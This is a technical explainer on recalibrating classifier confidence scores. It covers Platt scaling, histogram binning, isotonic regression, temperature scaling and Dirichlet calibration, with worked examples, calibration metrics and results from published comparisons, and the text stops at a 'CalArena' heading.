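# Recalibrating a trained model's confidence: Platt scaling, isotonic regression, histogram binning, temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration

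## What does it mean to recalibrate a confidence score?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and not spam for emails, or a thousand kinds of object for photographs. Most classifiers attach a number between 0 and 1 to each prediction. This number, the confidence, looks like the probability that the prediction is right, but it is often far from that probability. Post-hoc recalibration leaves the trained model unchanged and adds a small function that turns each raw score into a better estimate of the probability. The best-known methods are Platt scaling (1999), histogram binning (2001), isotonic regression (2002), temperature scaling (2017) and Dirichlet calibration (2019).

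The underlying idea is older than machine learning. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, trace it to weather forecasting and reprint a 1920 table that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. It rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain, so those forecasts were slightly low.

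Suppose a model gives a batch of predictions a confidence of 90% and gets 75% of them right. Suppose also that a false alarm does four times as much harm as a miss. The policy that minimizes expected harm is to act only when the probability of the event is above 4/(4+1) = 0.8. The model's 0.9 is above this threshold but the true 0.75 is below it, so anyone who trusts the score wrongly acts on all of these cases.

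### Calibration with two classes and with many

A model is calibrated if, of the cases it gives probability p, a share p turn out as predicted. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) write this as P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1. Because the definition applies to groups of predictions, one wrong prediction at 0.9 doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, but 25 wrong out of 100 at that confidence is evidence that it is overconfident.

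With two classes there is only one probability to check. With more, the model outputs a whole list of probabilities, and researchers use definitions of different strength:

- Confidence calibration looks at the top class only. Where the most likely class gets probability c, that class is correct in a share c of cases.
- Classwise calibration looks at each class separately. Where class i gets probability q, whether or not it comes top, a share q of cases belong to class i.
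- Multiclass calibration looks at the whole list. Among all cases that get the list (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the three classes occur 70%, 10% and 20% of the time.

The difference can matter a great deal when a decision depends on a class other than the most likely one. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnosis system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something else. Confidence calibration covers only the 50%, but the patient most needs to be able to trust the 10%. Multiclass calibration implies both weaker properties, but it is very hard to test directly when there are many classes, because almost no two cases have similar lists of predicted probabilities.

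### Where the score comes from

A neural network first computes a logit, which can be any real number, for each class. With two classes, one logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability: σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 1.10 gives 0.75 and a logit of 2.20 gives 0.9. Halving the logit therefore lowers the overconfident 0.9 to 0.75.

With K classes, the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities. It gives class k, whose logit is zₖ, the probability exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), so all K probabilities are positive and sum to one. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged.

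Neither function guarantees that the result matches any real frequency. Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on images in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the large one was more accurate but much too confident. They attribute this to the way large networks train. Once such a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, the easy way left to lower the training loss is to raise its confidence. The high confidence then carries over to new examples, on which the network is right less often. Large networks only tend to behave this way. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) points out that later work found calibration varies considerably with architecture and training.

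A language model's confidence can be measured in more than one way. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, using a softmax to assign a probability to every possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, the confidence can be the probability of the answer's letter. For a longer answer, it can be the product of the token probabilities, often with the T-th root taken for an answer of T tokens so that length alone does not lower the score. One can also prompt the model to state its confidence as a number. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that these signals are not interchangeable, and that a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another.

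Even a single kind of confidence score changes with how it is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question, which is heavily underconfident, and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which is overconfident. When models state their confidence as a number, the numbers cluster at a few round values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. A correction for a language model therefore applies only to one score, measured in one way, under one prompt.

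Developers rarely publish the figures that would show whether a model needs recalibrating. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. These figures matter because the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant can damage its calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that nearly all the base models tested were well calibrated when they answered directly, without reasoning first, but that further training could undo this.

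### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Suppose a model makes 200 predictions on a test set. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 100 of them, of which 75 are right, and 0.6 to the other 100, of which 60 are right. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. Here the point (0.6, 0.6) is on the diagonal, while (0.9, 0.75) is below it because the model is overconfident in its 0.9 predictions. Points above the diagonal would indicate underconfidence.

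Real scores seldom repeat exactly, so one sorts them into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and plots each bin's average confidence against its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the picture into one number. It is the average gap over the bins, weighted by how many predictions each holds:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

In the example that makes ½ · |0.75 − 0.9| + ½ · |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.075.

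The ECE depends on the bins, which the analyst chooses. If 75 of the predictions at 0.6 in the example were also right, both gaps would be 0.15 with separate bins, and so would the ECE. With one wide bin for all 200 predictions, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.75. The overestimates and underestimates would cancel, giving an ECE of zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never add any. For a real image classifier after Platt scaling, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with fifteen bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

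With limited data, ECE can also err in the opposite direction and come out too high. If ten predictions in a bin each have a true 0.9 chance of being correct, the number correct will more often than not differ from nine. Because ECE takes absolute values, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model and measured it on samples of 200 predictions. The standard fifteen-bin estimate was repeatedly well above zero. Bins with equal numbers of predictions were less biased than bins of equal width. The choice of estimate also affects which recalibration method appears best. When they compared three methods on each of ten image classifiers, the standard estimate and their most careful reference calculation gave the same best method for only three classifiers.

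*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator can reliably recover the true calibration error from a finite sample without some assumption about how accuracy varies with the score. An ECE is hard to interpret without its binning and sample size, and a small difference between two ECEs may not reflect a real difference in calibration.

### Log loss, the Brier score and refinement

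Two other measures, log loss and the Brier score, need no bins. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, averaged over cases. A right prediction at 0.9 has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and a wrong one has a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.30. The loss is infinite if the true outcome was given a probability of zero. The Brier score is the average squared difference between probability and outcome, so the same two predictions score 0.01 and 0.81. With many classes, the squared differences are added up over all of them. Both measures are proper scoring rules, meaning that the expected loss is lowest when the reported probability is the true one. For example, if a group of predictions is right 75% of the time, reporting 0.75 for each gives the lowest expected loss.

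Each of these losses is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. For each score s, let C be the share of cases with that score that turn out as predicted. The calibration error is the extra loss from reporting s instead of C. The refinement error is the loss that would remain if the model reported C, and it is small when the scores separate the cases well. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the calibration error is the average of (s − C)² and the refinement error is the average of C(1 − C). For log loss, the calibration error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the refinement error is the average entropy of C.

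If we treat the 200 predictions as the whole population, we can work this out for the raw scores, for a correction that changes 0.9 to 0.75 and leaves 0.6 unchanged, and for a rule that always reports the overall accuracy of 135/200 = 0.675.

| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score (calibration + refinement) | Log loss (calibration + refinement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.225 (0.011 + 0.214) | 0.664 (0.046 + 0.618) |
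| Corrected: 0.75 or 0.6 | 0 | 0.214 (0 + 0.214) | 0.618 (0 + 0.618) |
| Constant: 0.675 | 0 | 0.219 (0 + 0.219) | 0.631 (0 + 0.631) |

The correction and the constant both have an ECE of zero, but the constant discards the model's information about which predictions were more likely to be right. The loss from this is modest here because the two groups were not very different, and the constant even beats the raw scores. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a starker case, in which an event happens 90% of the time for one half of the inputs and 10% of the time for the other half. A model that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but useless. Its Brier score is 0.25, against 0.09 for a model that outputs 0.9 for the first half and 0.1 for the second.

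For this reason, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 recalibration experiments, ranks methods by how much they lower the Brier score and treats ECE as a side diagnostic. The change in Brier score includes any damage a method does to refinement, which the change in ECE leaves out.

### Fitting the correction

To recalibrate a trained model f, we keep it fixed and run it on a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. We then choose a function g, called the calibration map, that minimises the log loss or Brier score of g(f(x)) on those examples, and from then on we report g(f(x)) in place of f(x). Because g takes only the model's scores as input, the method works even when we can't access the model's internals. We must choose g from a restricted family, such as curves with one or two parameters or functions that never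 decrease, because calibration sets are usually small and an unrestricted function could memorise the label that goes with each score.

Recalibration can greatly reduce calibration error. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of several language models had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.16 and 0.27, and an increasing function fitted on a calibration set reduced it to between 0.005 and 0.032.

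Recalibration cannot improve refinement, because g gives cases with the same score the same probability. If 25 of the 100 predictions at 0.9 are wrong, g cannot separate them from the 75 correct ones. A map that keeps different scores different leaves the refinement error unchanged, and one that merges scores either raises it or leaves it unchanged. Berta and colleagues (2025) use this to define refinement error as the loss that remains after the best possible map, and calibration error as the loss that this map removes. Reducing refinement error takes a better model or more informative inputs.

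Recalibration can still raise accuracy. Silva Filho and colleagues give a toy example with ten cases and three classes. Six of the cases get the scores (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), although the true class shares among them are 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6. Replacing the scores with those shares moves the top prediction for those six cases from class 1 to class 2, which raises the total number of correct predictions from four to six. The Brier score falls from 0.71 to 0.52, entirely because calibration error falls.

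Fitting g requires examples the model was not trained on, because the model has already adapted to its training labels. For example, the model may be right on 99% of the training examples to which it gives 0.9, but on only 75% of new ones. A map fitted to the training examples would then raise 0.9 towards 0.99, when it should lower it to 0.75. Guo and colleagues allow the calibration set to be the same as the validation set, the held-out data that developers use to tune a model's settings. For cases where labels are scarce, Platt originally proposed splitting the training data in three, fitting a model on two parts and a map on the third, repeating this until each part has been held out once, and averaging the three resulting pairs. Measuring how well the recalibration worked requires another set of examples, not used for either the model or the map.

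Recalibration assumes, as Guo and colleagues state explicitly, that the calibration set and the cases the model is later used on come from the same source. The correct value for a score of 0.9 depends on both the model and the data. If later cases are harder and the model is right on only 60% of those it scores at 0.9, the map will still convert 0.9 to 0.75.

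## How do the four simplest methods correct a score?

Histogram binning, isotonic regression, Platt scaling and temperature scaling differ mainly in the kind of function they fit as the calibration map. The first two fit step functions, while Platt scaling and temperature scaling fit smooth curves with only one or two parameters.

Most of this is easiest to follow with two classes, a positive one (label 1) and a negative one (label 0), where the raw score is the model's probability for the positive class. Take a calibration set of eight cases, far too few in practice but enough to do by hand:

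| Raw score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Histogram binning, two bins | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

### Histogram binning

Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of positives among the calibration cases in its bin. With one bin below 0.5 and one above, that share is one in four in the lower bin and three in four in the upper bin. A new score below 0.5 therefore becomes 0.25, and one above 0.5 becomes 0.75.

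In *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) used histogram binning to decide which past donors a charity should write to. A letter cost $0.68, so it was worth sending only if the probability of a gift times its expected size exceeded $0.68. For someone likely to give $13.60, the break-even probability is 5%, which was also roughly the share of people who gave. One of their models was a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the input features as independent within each class. Real features overlap, so the model in effect counts the same evidence several times, and its probabilities end up too close to 0 or 1 even when it ranks people well. Zadrozny and Elkan sorted the 95,412 training cases by score, divided them into ten bins of equal size and reported the share of donors in each bin.

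Bins with equal numbers of cases are usually safer than bins of equal width. A neural network may give most of its predictions a confidence above 0.9, so ten equal-width bins could leave only a handful of cases in each of the first nine.

Using many bins makes each frequency noisy because it is based on few cases, while using too few merges scores whose differences were informative. In the example, binning raises the Brier score on the eight calibration cases from 0.175 for the raw scores to 0.188, because it gives 0.1 and 0.4 the same value.

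### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression determines the bins from the data. It assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability, and it fits the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. Zadrozny and Elkan proposed it for recalibration in 2002.

The usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators, starts by giving each case its own label as its output, in order of score: 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1. Wherever an output is higher than the next, it replaces both with their average. The 1 at score 0.3 comes before the 0 at 0.4, so both become 0.5. The 1 at 0.6 comes before the 0 at 0.7, so those become 0.5 as well. The result, 0 0 0.5 0.5 0.5 0.5 1 1, never decreases, so the algorithm stops. On larger sets, a new average may be lower than the output of the group before it. The algorithm then merges the two groups, weighting each by its number of cases.

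The Brier score on the calibration cases is now 0.125. The fit can never raise this score above its raw value, since leaving every score unchanged is also a non-decreasing map. The Brier score may still rise on new cases, because some of the steps will reflect chance patterns in the calibration labels.

Outputs of exactly 0 and 1 are particularly risky. Isotonic regression outputs 0 for the calibration case with the lowest score if that case is negative, and 1 for the case with the highest score if that case is positive. In the example, the probability of 0 for every score up to 0.2 is based on only two cases. If a later case with a score of 0.15 turns out positive, its log loss is infinite, and so is the average over the whole test set. The problem is easy to miss in the Brier score, because each case can add at most 1 to the sum. Histogram binning has the same weakness when all the labels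 in a bin agree. A simple fix is to keep outputs from reaching 0 or 1. With a floor of 0.001, the log loss for that same case is −ln 0.001 = 6.9.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling applies a linear function to the model's logit z, then the sigmoid, to get the corrected probability q = σ(az + b). The slope a and offset b minimize log loss on the calibration set. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.2, a logit of 3 becomes 1.3, and the probability falls from σ(3) = 0.953 to σ(1.3) = 0.786.

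Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, designed the method for support vector machines, classifiers that output a signed distance from the boundary between two classes and no probability at all. The choice of a sigmoid has a justification in probability theory. Suppose that the scores of positive cases follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and variance s², that those of negative cases follow one with mean μ₀ and the same variance, and that a share π of all cases is positive. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds that a case with score z is positive is

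ln(π / (1 − π)) + [(z − μ₀)² − (z − μ₁)²] / 2s²

When we multiply out the squares, the z² terms cancel and a straight line az + b remains, with

a = (μ₁ − μ₀) / s² and b = ln(π / (1 − π)) − (μ₁² − μ₀²) / 2s²

The sigmoid turns log odds into a probability, so the probability is σ(az + b). The values a = 0.5 and b = −0.2 used above come from means of 1 and −1, a variance of 4 and 45% positives.

If the two variances differ, a z² term remains. The curve then reverses direction at some point, after which a higher score means a lower probability. Platt saw this as a flaw of fitting a separate normal distribution to each class. He also observed that the scores of real support vector machines were far from normal and looked closer to exponential. Applying Bayes' rule to two exponential distributions also gives a sigmoid. Platt therefore fitted a and b directly, without fitting the distributions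 first.

Fitting Platt scaling's parameters to labels of 0 and 1 can make its outputs too extreme when the calibration set is small. Suppose four positives all have a score of 1 and four negatives all have a score of −1. The log loss keeps falling as the slope a grows, so the best fit is an infinitely steep curve that outputs only 0 and 1. Platt therefore softened the targets. With N₊ positives and N₋ negatives, the target is (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for positives and 1/(N₋ + 2) for negatives. In this example the targets are 5/6 and 1/6, and the best fit outputs exactly those values, with a slope of ln 5 ≈ 1.61. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) notes that these targets follow from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels. In large sets they are close to 0 and 1. With 1,000 positives, for example, the target for positives is 0.999.

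Platt's original fitting procedure could also run into numerical errors. *A note on Platt's probabilistic outputs for support vector machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng, 2007) gives a replacement that avoids them and provably converges. For example, at az + b = 40, the sigmoid is so close to 1 that a computer using standard precision rounds it to exactly 1. If the label is 0, the computed loss is then −ln(1 − 1), which is infinite, although the correct value is 40. Rewriting the loss as 40 + ln(1 + exp(−40)) gives the right answer because it avoids taking the logarithm of 0.

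It also matters whether the sigmoid receives logits or probabilities. With logits, a = 1 and b = 0 reproduce the original scores, so the method can leave a calibrated model unchanged. With probabilities, no values of a and b do this. Silva Filho and colleagues' warning that this kind of correction will spoil an already calibrated model applies when the inputs are probabilities. Scikit-learn, a widely used software library, implements the method with probabilities, so Berta and colleagues test that version in *CalArena*.

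### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits z by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax, giving q = softmax(z/T). Guo and colleagues, who introduced it as a calibration method, chose T by minimizing log loss on the calibration set. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 at T = 1 (the uncorrected model) and 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at T = 2. The probabilities approach equality as T grows, and the top class's probability approaches 1 as T shrinks towards zero. With two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and no offset.

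Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Platt scaling can change the predicted class when b isn't zero. With the values above, a logit of 0.3 becomes −0.05, and the prediction changes from positive to negative.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which of two cases has the higher top probability. Suppose one case has logits (4, 2, 0) and another has (4, 2.2, −6). At T = 1, the first case has the higher top probability, 0.867 against 0.858. At T = 2, the second does, 0.708 against 0.665, because its third logit is too low for that class to gain much probability. Anyone who sends the least confident predictions to a human reviewer may therefore select different cases after the correction.

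The fit is easy because there is only one number to find and the loss is convex in β = 1/T, meaning that it has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. For a case with true class y, the log loss is

−β z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(β zⱼ)

The first term is linear in β. The second derivative of the second term is the variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities, which can't be negative, so the whole curve bends upwards. Guo and colleagues report that a standard solver finds the best temperature in ten steps, which take a fraction of a second.

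The slope of this loss is Σⱼ qⱼzⱼ − z_y, the expected logit under the scaled probabilities minus the true class's logit. At the best temperature, the slope averages zero over the calibration set, so the true class's average logit equals its expected value under the scaled probabilities. Suppose every calibration case has the logits (4, 2, 0), and the three classes are true in 70%, 17.5% and 12.5% of cases. The true class's average logit is 0.7 · 4 + 0.175 · 2 = 3.15. The expected value is 3.70 at T = 1, which is too high because the model is overconfident, and 3.15 at T = 2. The fitted temperature is therefore 2. The resulting probabilities, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, still miss the true shares by several points because a single parameter can satisfy only one such equation. Among all the probabilities that satisfy it, temperature scaling gives those with the highest entropy, meaning the most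 spread out.

When a model provides only probabilities, we can divide their logarithms by T instead of dividing the logits, as Berta and colleagues do throughout *CalArena*. The result is the same because the logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a constant shared by all classes, and subtracting the same constant from every class doesn't change the softmax.

Language models have another setting called temperature. It also divides the logits by a number, but the user chooses that number to make generated text more or less varied, and it changes which tokens the model produces. A calibration temperature is fitted to labelled data and changes only the probability reported for an answer. A value that works well for generating text may not give calibrated confidence, and vice versa.

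### How much data do they need?

| Method | What the calibration set determines | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | One frequency per bin | Little, but refinement suffers if the true frequency varies within a bin |
| Isotonic regression | The edges and heights of all the steps | The true frequency never falls as the score rises |
| Platt scaling | a and b | The log odds are a straight line in the score |
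| Temperature scaling | T | Every logit is off by the same factor |

Histogram binning sets each bin's output using only the cases in that bin. If a bin holds 100 cases and the true frequency is 0.7, the standard error of its output is √(0.7 · 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, so an output of 0.65 or 0.75 would be unremarkable. Halving that error takes 400 cases in each bin. Platt scaling fits two numbers to all the cases and temperature scaling fits one, so their estimates become precise with much less data. But if the true relation between score and frequency doesn't have the shape the method assumes, more data won't fix the mismatch.

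In *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression on boosted decision trees, which combine many trees, each trained with more weight on the cases earlier trees got wrong. On eight two-class problems, they recalibrated the models with sets of 32 to 8,192 cases, doubling the size each time and running ten trials per problem. Recalibration reduced the average squared error even with very small sets. Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression below about 2,000 cases, where isotonic regression overfitted.

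I would not treat 2,000 as a general threshold, though it often gets quoted as one.

Boosting pulls scores away from 0 and 1, and a sigmoid corrects this distortion well. For several other models, including naive Bayes and single decision trees, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that isotonic regression worked somewhat better than a sigmoid with only 1,000 cases, probably because the sigmoid was the wrong shape. The small neural networks of the time were already well calibrated, and recalibration made them slightly worse.

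### Why binning can come with a guarantee

Binned outputs have one theoretical advantage. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved a limit on how far each bin's output can be from the true frequency, whatever the model and whatever the relation between scores and labels. The proof needs only that the calibration cases and later cases are independent draws from the same source. With B bins, the following holds for all of them at once with probability at least 1 − α:

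error in a bin ≤ √(2V ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N

Here N is the number of calibration cases in the bin and V is the variance of their labels. The guarantee needs many cases to be useful. For ten bins, α = 0.1 and an observed frequency of 0.7, the limit is 0.33 with 100 cases per bin, which is nearly useless. It falls to 0.07 with 1,000 and to 0.02 with 10,000.

Gupta and colleagues also proved that no method with a one-to-one map, such as Platt or temperature scaling, can have such a guarantee, even with unlimited calibration data. To see why, imagine two sources of data. In one, every case has a 50% chance of being positive. In the other, a coin toss has fixed the label of each possible score in advance, so that, for example, 0.7312 is always positive and 0.7313 always negative. If no score occurs twice, calibration sets from the two sources look the same. A one-to-one map keeps scores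 distinct, so outputs close to 0.5 would be right for the first source but wrong by about 0.5 on every case from the second. A bin that outputs 0.5 is calibrated for both sources, because half of the many cases given this output are positive either way.

Real frequencies seldom jump like this from one score to the next. The theorem limits the guarantees that smooth maps can have without further assumptions, but it doesn't imply that they will do badly on ordinary data, and in *CalArena* they generally beat binning.

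The first proofs for equal-count bins required splitting the calibration set into one part for placing the bin edges and another for estimating the frequencies. In *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) showed on credit-default data that this split noticeably worsens the results. They then proved guarantees for the original method, which uses every case for both purposes. The proof relies on the fact that, once we know the scores at two edges, the cases between them still behave like independent draws from that interval.

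Kumar and colleagues combined the two approaches in the scaling-binning calibrator. It first fits a smooth curve, such as Platt's sigmoid, on one part of the calibration set. It then uses a second part to divide the curve's outputs into equal-count bins, and a third to average the curve's outputs in each bin. That average becomes the reported probability. Histogram binning would average the labels instead. Labels are all 0 or 1, whereas the curve's outputs within a bin might range only from 0.65 to 0.75. If the outputs are spread evenly over that range, the average of 100 of them has a standard error of 0.003, compared with 0.046 for the average of 100 labels.

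The combined method needs much less data than histogram binning. To reach a calibration error of ε with B bins, histogram binning needs a number of cases proportional to B/ε², while the combined method needs roughly 1/ε² + B. For ten bins and an error of 0.02, ignoring constants and logarithms, histogram binning needs 25,000 cases and the combined method needs 2,510. When Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier with 1,000 cases and 100 bins per class, the combined method had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning.

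Its guarantee is weaker than histogram binning's, because it ensures only a result close to that of the best curve in the chosen family. If no sigmoid fits the data, the binned sigmoid may be wrong too. But the method has only B possible outputs, so one can measure its error with enough fresh labelled cases.

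## What does Dirichlet calibration add, and which method works best?

Temperature scaling applies one temperature to every class, so it can't fix a model that overestimates some classes and underestimates others. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, give the example of a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. After temperature scaling, the network's confidence in its top class was nearly calibrated, but the predicted probability was too high in every bin for one class and too low for another.

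### Correcting each class against the rest

In 2002, Zadrozny and Elkan handled multiple classes with one-versus-rest recalibration, which treats a K-class problem as K two-class problems. The method fits a separate map for each class, for example by isotonic regression, from that class's score to the probability that a case belongs to it. The K outputs seldom add up to 1, so the method then divides each by their sum.

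Dividing by the sum can undo the calibration. Suppose the three maps give a case 0.6, 0.45 and 0.15. These add up to 1.2, so division turns them into 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. For another case, the first map may again give 0.6 but the outputs add up to 0.8, so the 0.6 becomes 0.75. Even if exactly 60% of the cases with a first output of 0.6 belong to class 1, the new values of 0.5 and 0.75 may not match how often class 1 occurs among the cases that receive them.

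### Vector and matrix scaling

Guo and colleagues extended Platt scaling to all the logits at once. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so the logit zₖ becomes aₖzₖ + bₖ before the softmax. Matrix scaling replaces the list of logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K × K matrix of weights. The weight in row i and column j sets how much class j's logit contributes to the corrected logit of class i. If all the weights off the diagonal are zero, matrix scaling is the same as vector scaling.

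The extra freedom is expensive. With 100 classes, temperature scaling fits one number, vector scaling fits 200 and matrix scaling fits 10,100.

### Deriving Dirichlet calibration

Kull and colleagues arrived at almost the same formula as matrix scaling from a probability model, much as one can derive Platt scaling from normally distributed scores. Let q be the list of K probabilities that the model outputs. Take all the cases whose true class is i, and suppose that their lists follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for lists of positive numbers that sum to one. Its density is

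fᵢ(q) = (1 / B(αᵢ)) · Πⱼ qⱼ^(αᵢⱼ − 1)

The positive numbers αᵢⱼ set the shape of the distribution, and B(αᵢ) is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. If a share πᵢ of all cases belongs to class i, Bayes' rule gives

P(class i | q) = πᵢ fᵢ(q) / Σₘ πₘ fₘ(q)

The logarithm of the numerator is

ln πᵢ − ln B(αᵢ) + Σⱼ (αᵢⱼ − 1) ln qⱼ

This is linear in the logarithms of the model's probabilities, with weights wᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ − 1 and offset bᵢ = ln πᵢ − ln B(αᵢ). Exponentiating these values and dividing by their sum is exactly what the softmax does, so the corrected probabilities are

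softmax(W ln q + b)

The weights in W can take any value, although the derivation produces only weights above −1 because every αᵢⱼ is positive. Adding the same number to a whole column of W changes every class's logit by the same amount, which doesn't affect the softmax, so every W is equivalent to one whose weights are all above −1. One can therefore fit W and b directly by minimizing log loss, without estimating any Dirichlet distributions. The predictions don't have to follow Dirichlet distributions either, just as Platt scaling doesn't need normally distributed scores.

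The map leaves the probabilities unchanged when W is the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and b = 0. It is temperature scaling when W = I/T and b = 0. With two classes, it is the same as beta calibration, an earlier method that outputs σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c) for a score p. Beta calibration with a = b is Platt scaling on the logit.

To see what the offsets can do, take q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), W = I and b = (0, ln 2, 0). The offset doubles the value for class 2, giving 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum gives (0.46, 0.46, 0.08). Temperature scaling can't make classes 1 and 2 equal at any finite temperature, because the class that starts with the higher probability always keeps it.

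The off-diagonal weights correct for pairs of classes that the model confuses. For a network that reads house numbers, Kull and colleagues fitted a map that raises the probability of a 2 whenever the network gives a high probability to an 8. The map reduced the number of 2s misread as 8s in the test images by 26.

Dirichlet calibration has K(K + 1) parameters, as many as matrix scaling, so it overfits just as easily. For neural networks, Kull and colleagues therefore minimized

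log loss + λ · (average of wᵢⱼ² over i ≠ j) + μ · (average of bᵢ²)

A large λ pushes the off-diagonal weights towards zero, and a large μ does the same to the offsets. Neither penalty applies to the diagonal weights, so each class can still have its own multiplier. Kull and colleagues chose λ and μ by cross-validation, fitting the map on part of the calibration set, checking it on the rest, and repeating this with different parts held back.

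### The comparisons of 2017 and 2019

Guo and colleagues had compared most of the simpler methods two years earlier. Their results for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, became the usual argument for temperature scaling:

| Method | ECE | Share of wrong predictions | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 16.53% | 27.83% | 1.50 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.04 |
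| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% | 1.05 |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% | 1.44 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% | 1.21 |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% | 2.56 |

Matrix scaling fitted 10,100 parameters to 5,000 calibration images and made the network worse on every measure. On the ten-class version of the task, where it has 110 parameters, it lowered the ECE of a network of the same design from 4.6% to 1.0%. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, so it did no better than temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of neural networks has a simple structure, and that a map with tens of thousands of parameters will overfit a small calibration set even with a penalty.

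Kull and colleagues disputed the second conclusion. They first tested Dirichlet calibration on models other than deep networks, combining 21 datasets of 3 to 15 classes with 11 kinds of classifier. It had the best average rank on log loss, 2.25 out of 7, against 2.92 for one-versus-rest beta calibration, 4.48 for isotonic regression and 4.61 for temperature scaling. The lead was largest for naive Bayes. On a dataset that rates cars, Dirichlet calibration cut the log loss of naive Bayes from 1.56 to 0.38, while temperature scaling didn't improve it. But isotonic regression did better on decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and beta calibration did better on random forests.

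The advantage nearly disappeared on 14 deep-network cases. Penalized Dirichlet calibration had a better average rank than temperature scaling, but the difference was not statistically significant. On log-loss, Dirichlet calibration did better on five of the six networks with ten classes of photographs, while temperature scaling did better on five of the six with 100 classes. On many of the networks, the fitted Dirichlet map was very close to plain temperature scaling.

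Some networks needed the off-diagonal weights. Kull and colleagues fitted matrix scaling with their penalty, then set its off-diagonal weights to zero. This made almost no difference in six of the 14 cases, but it made the predictions significantly worse in the other eight.

### CalArena

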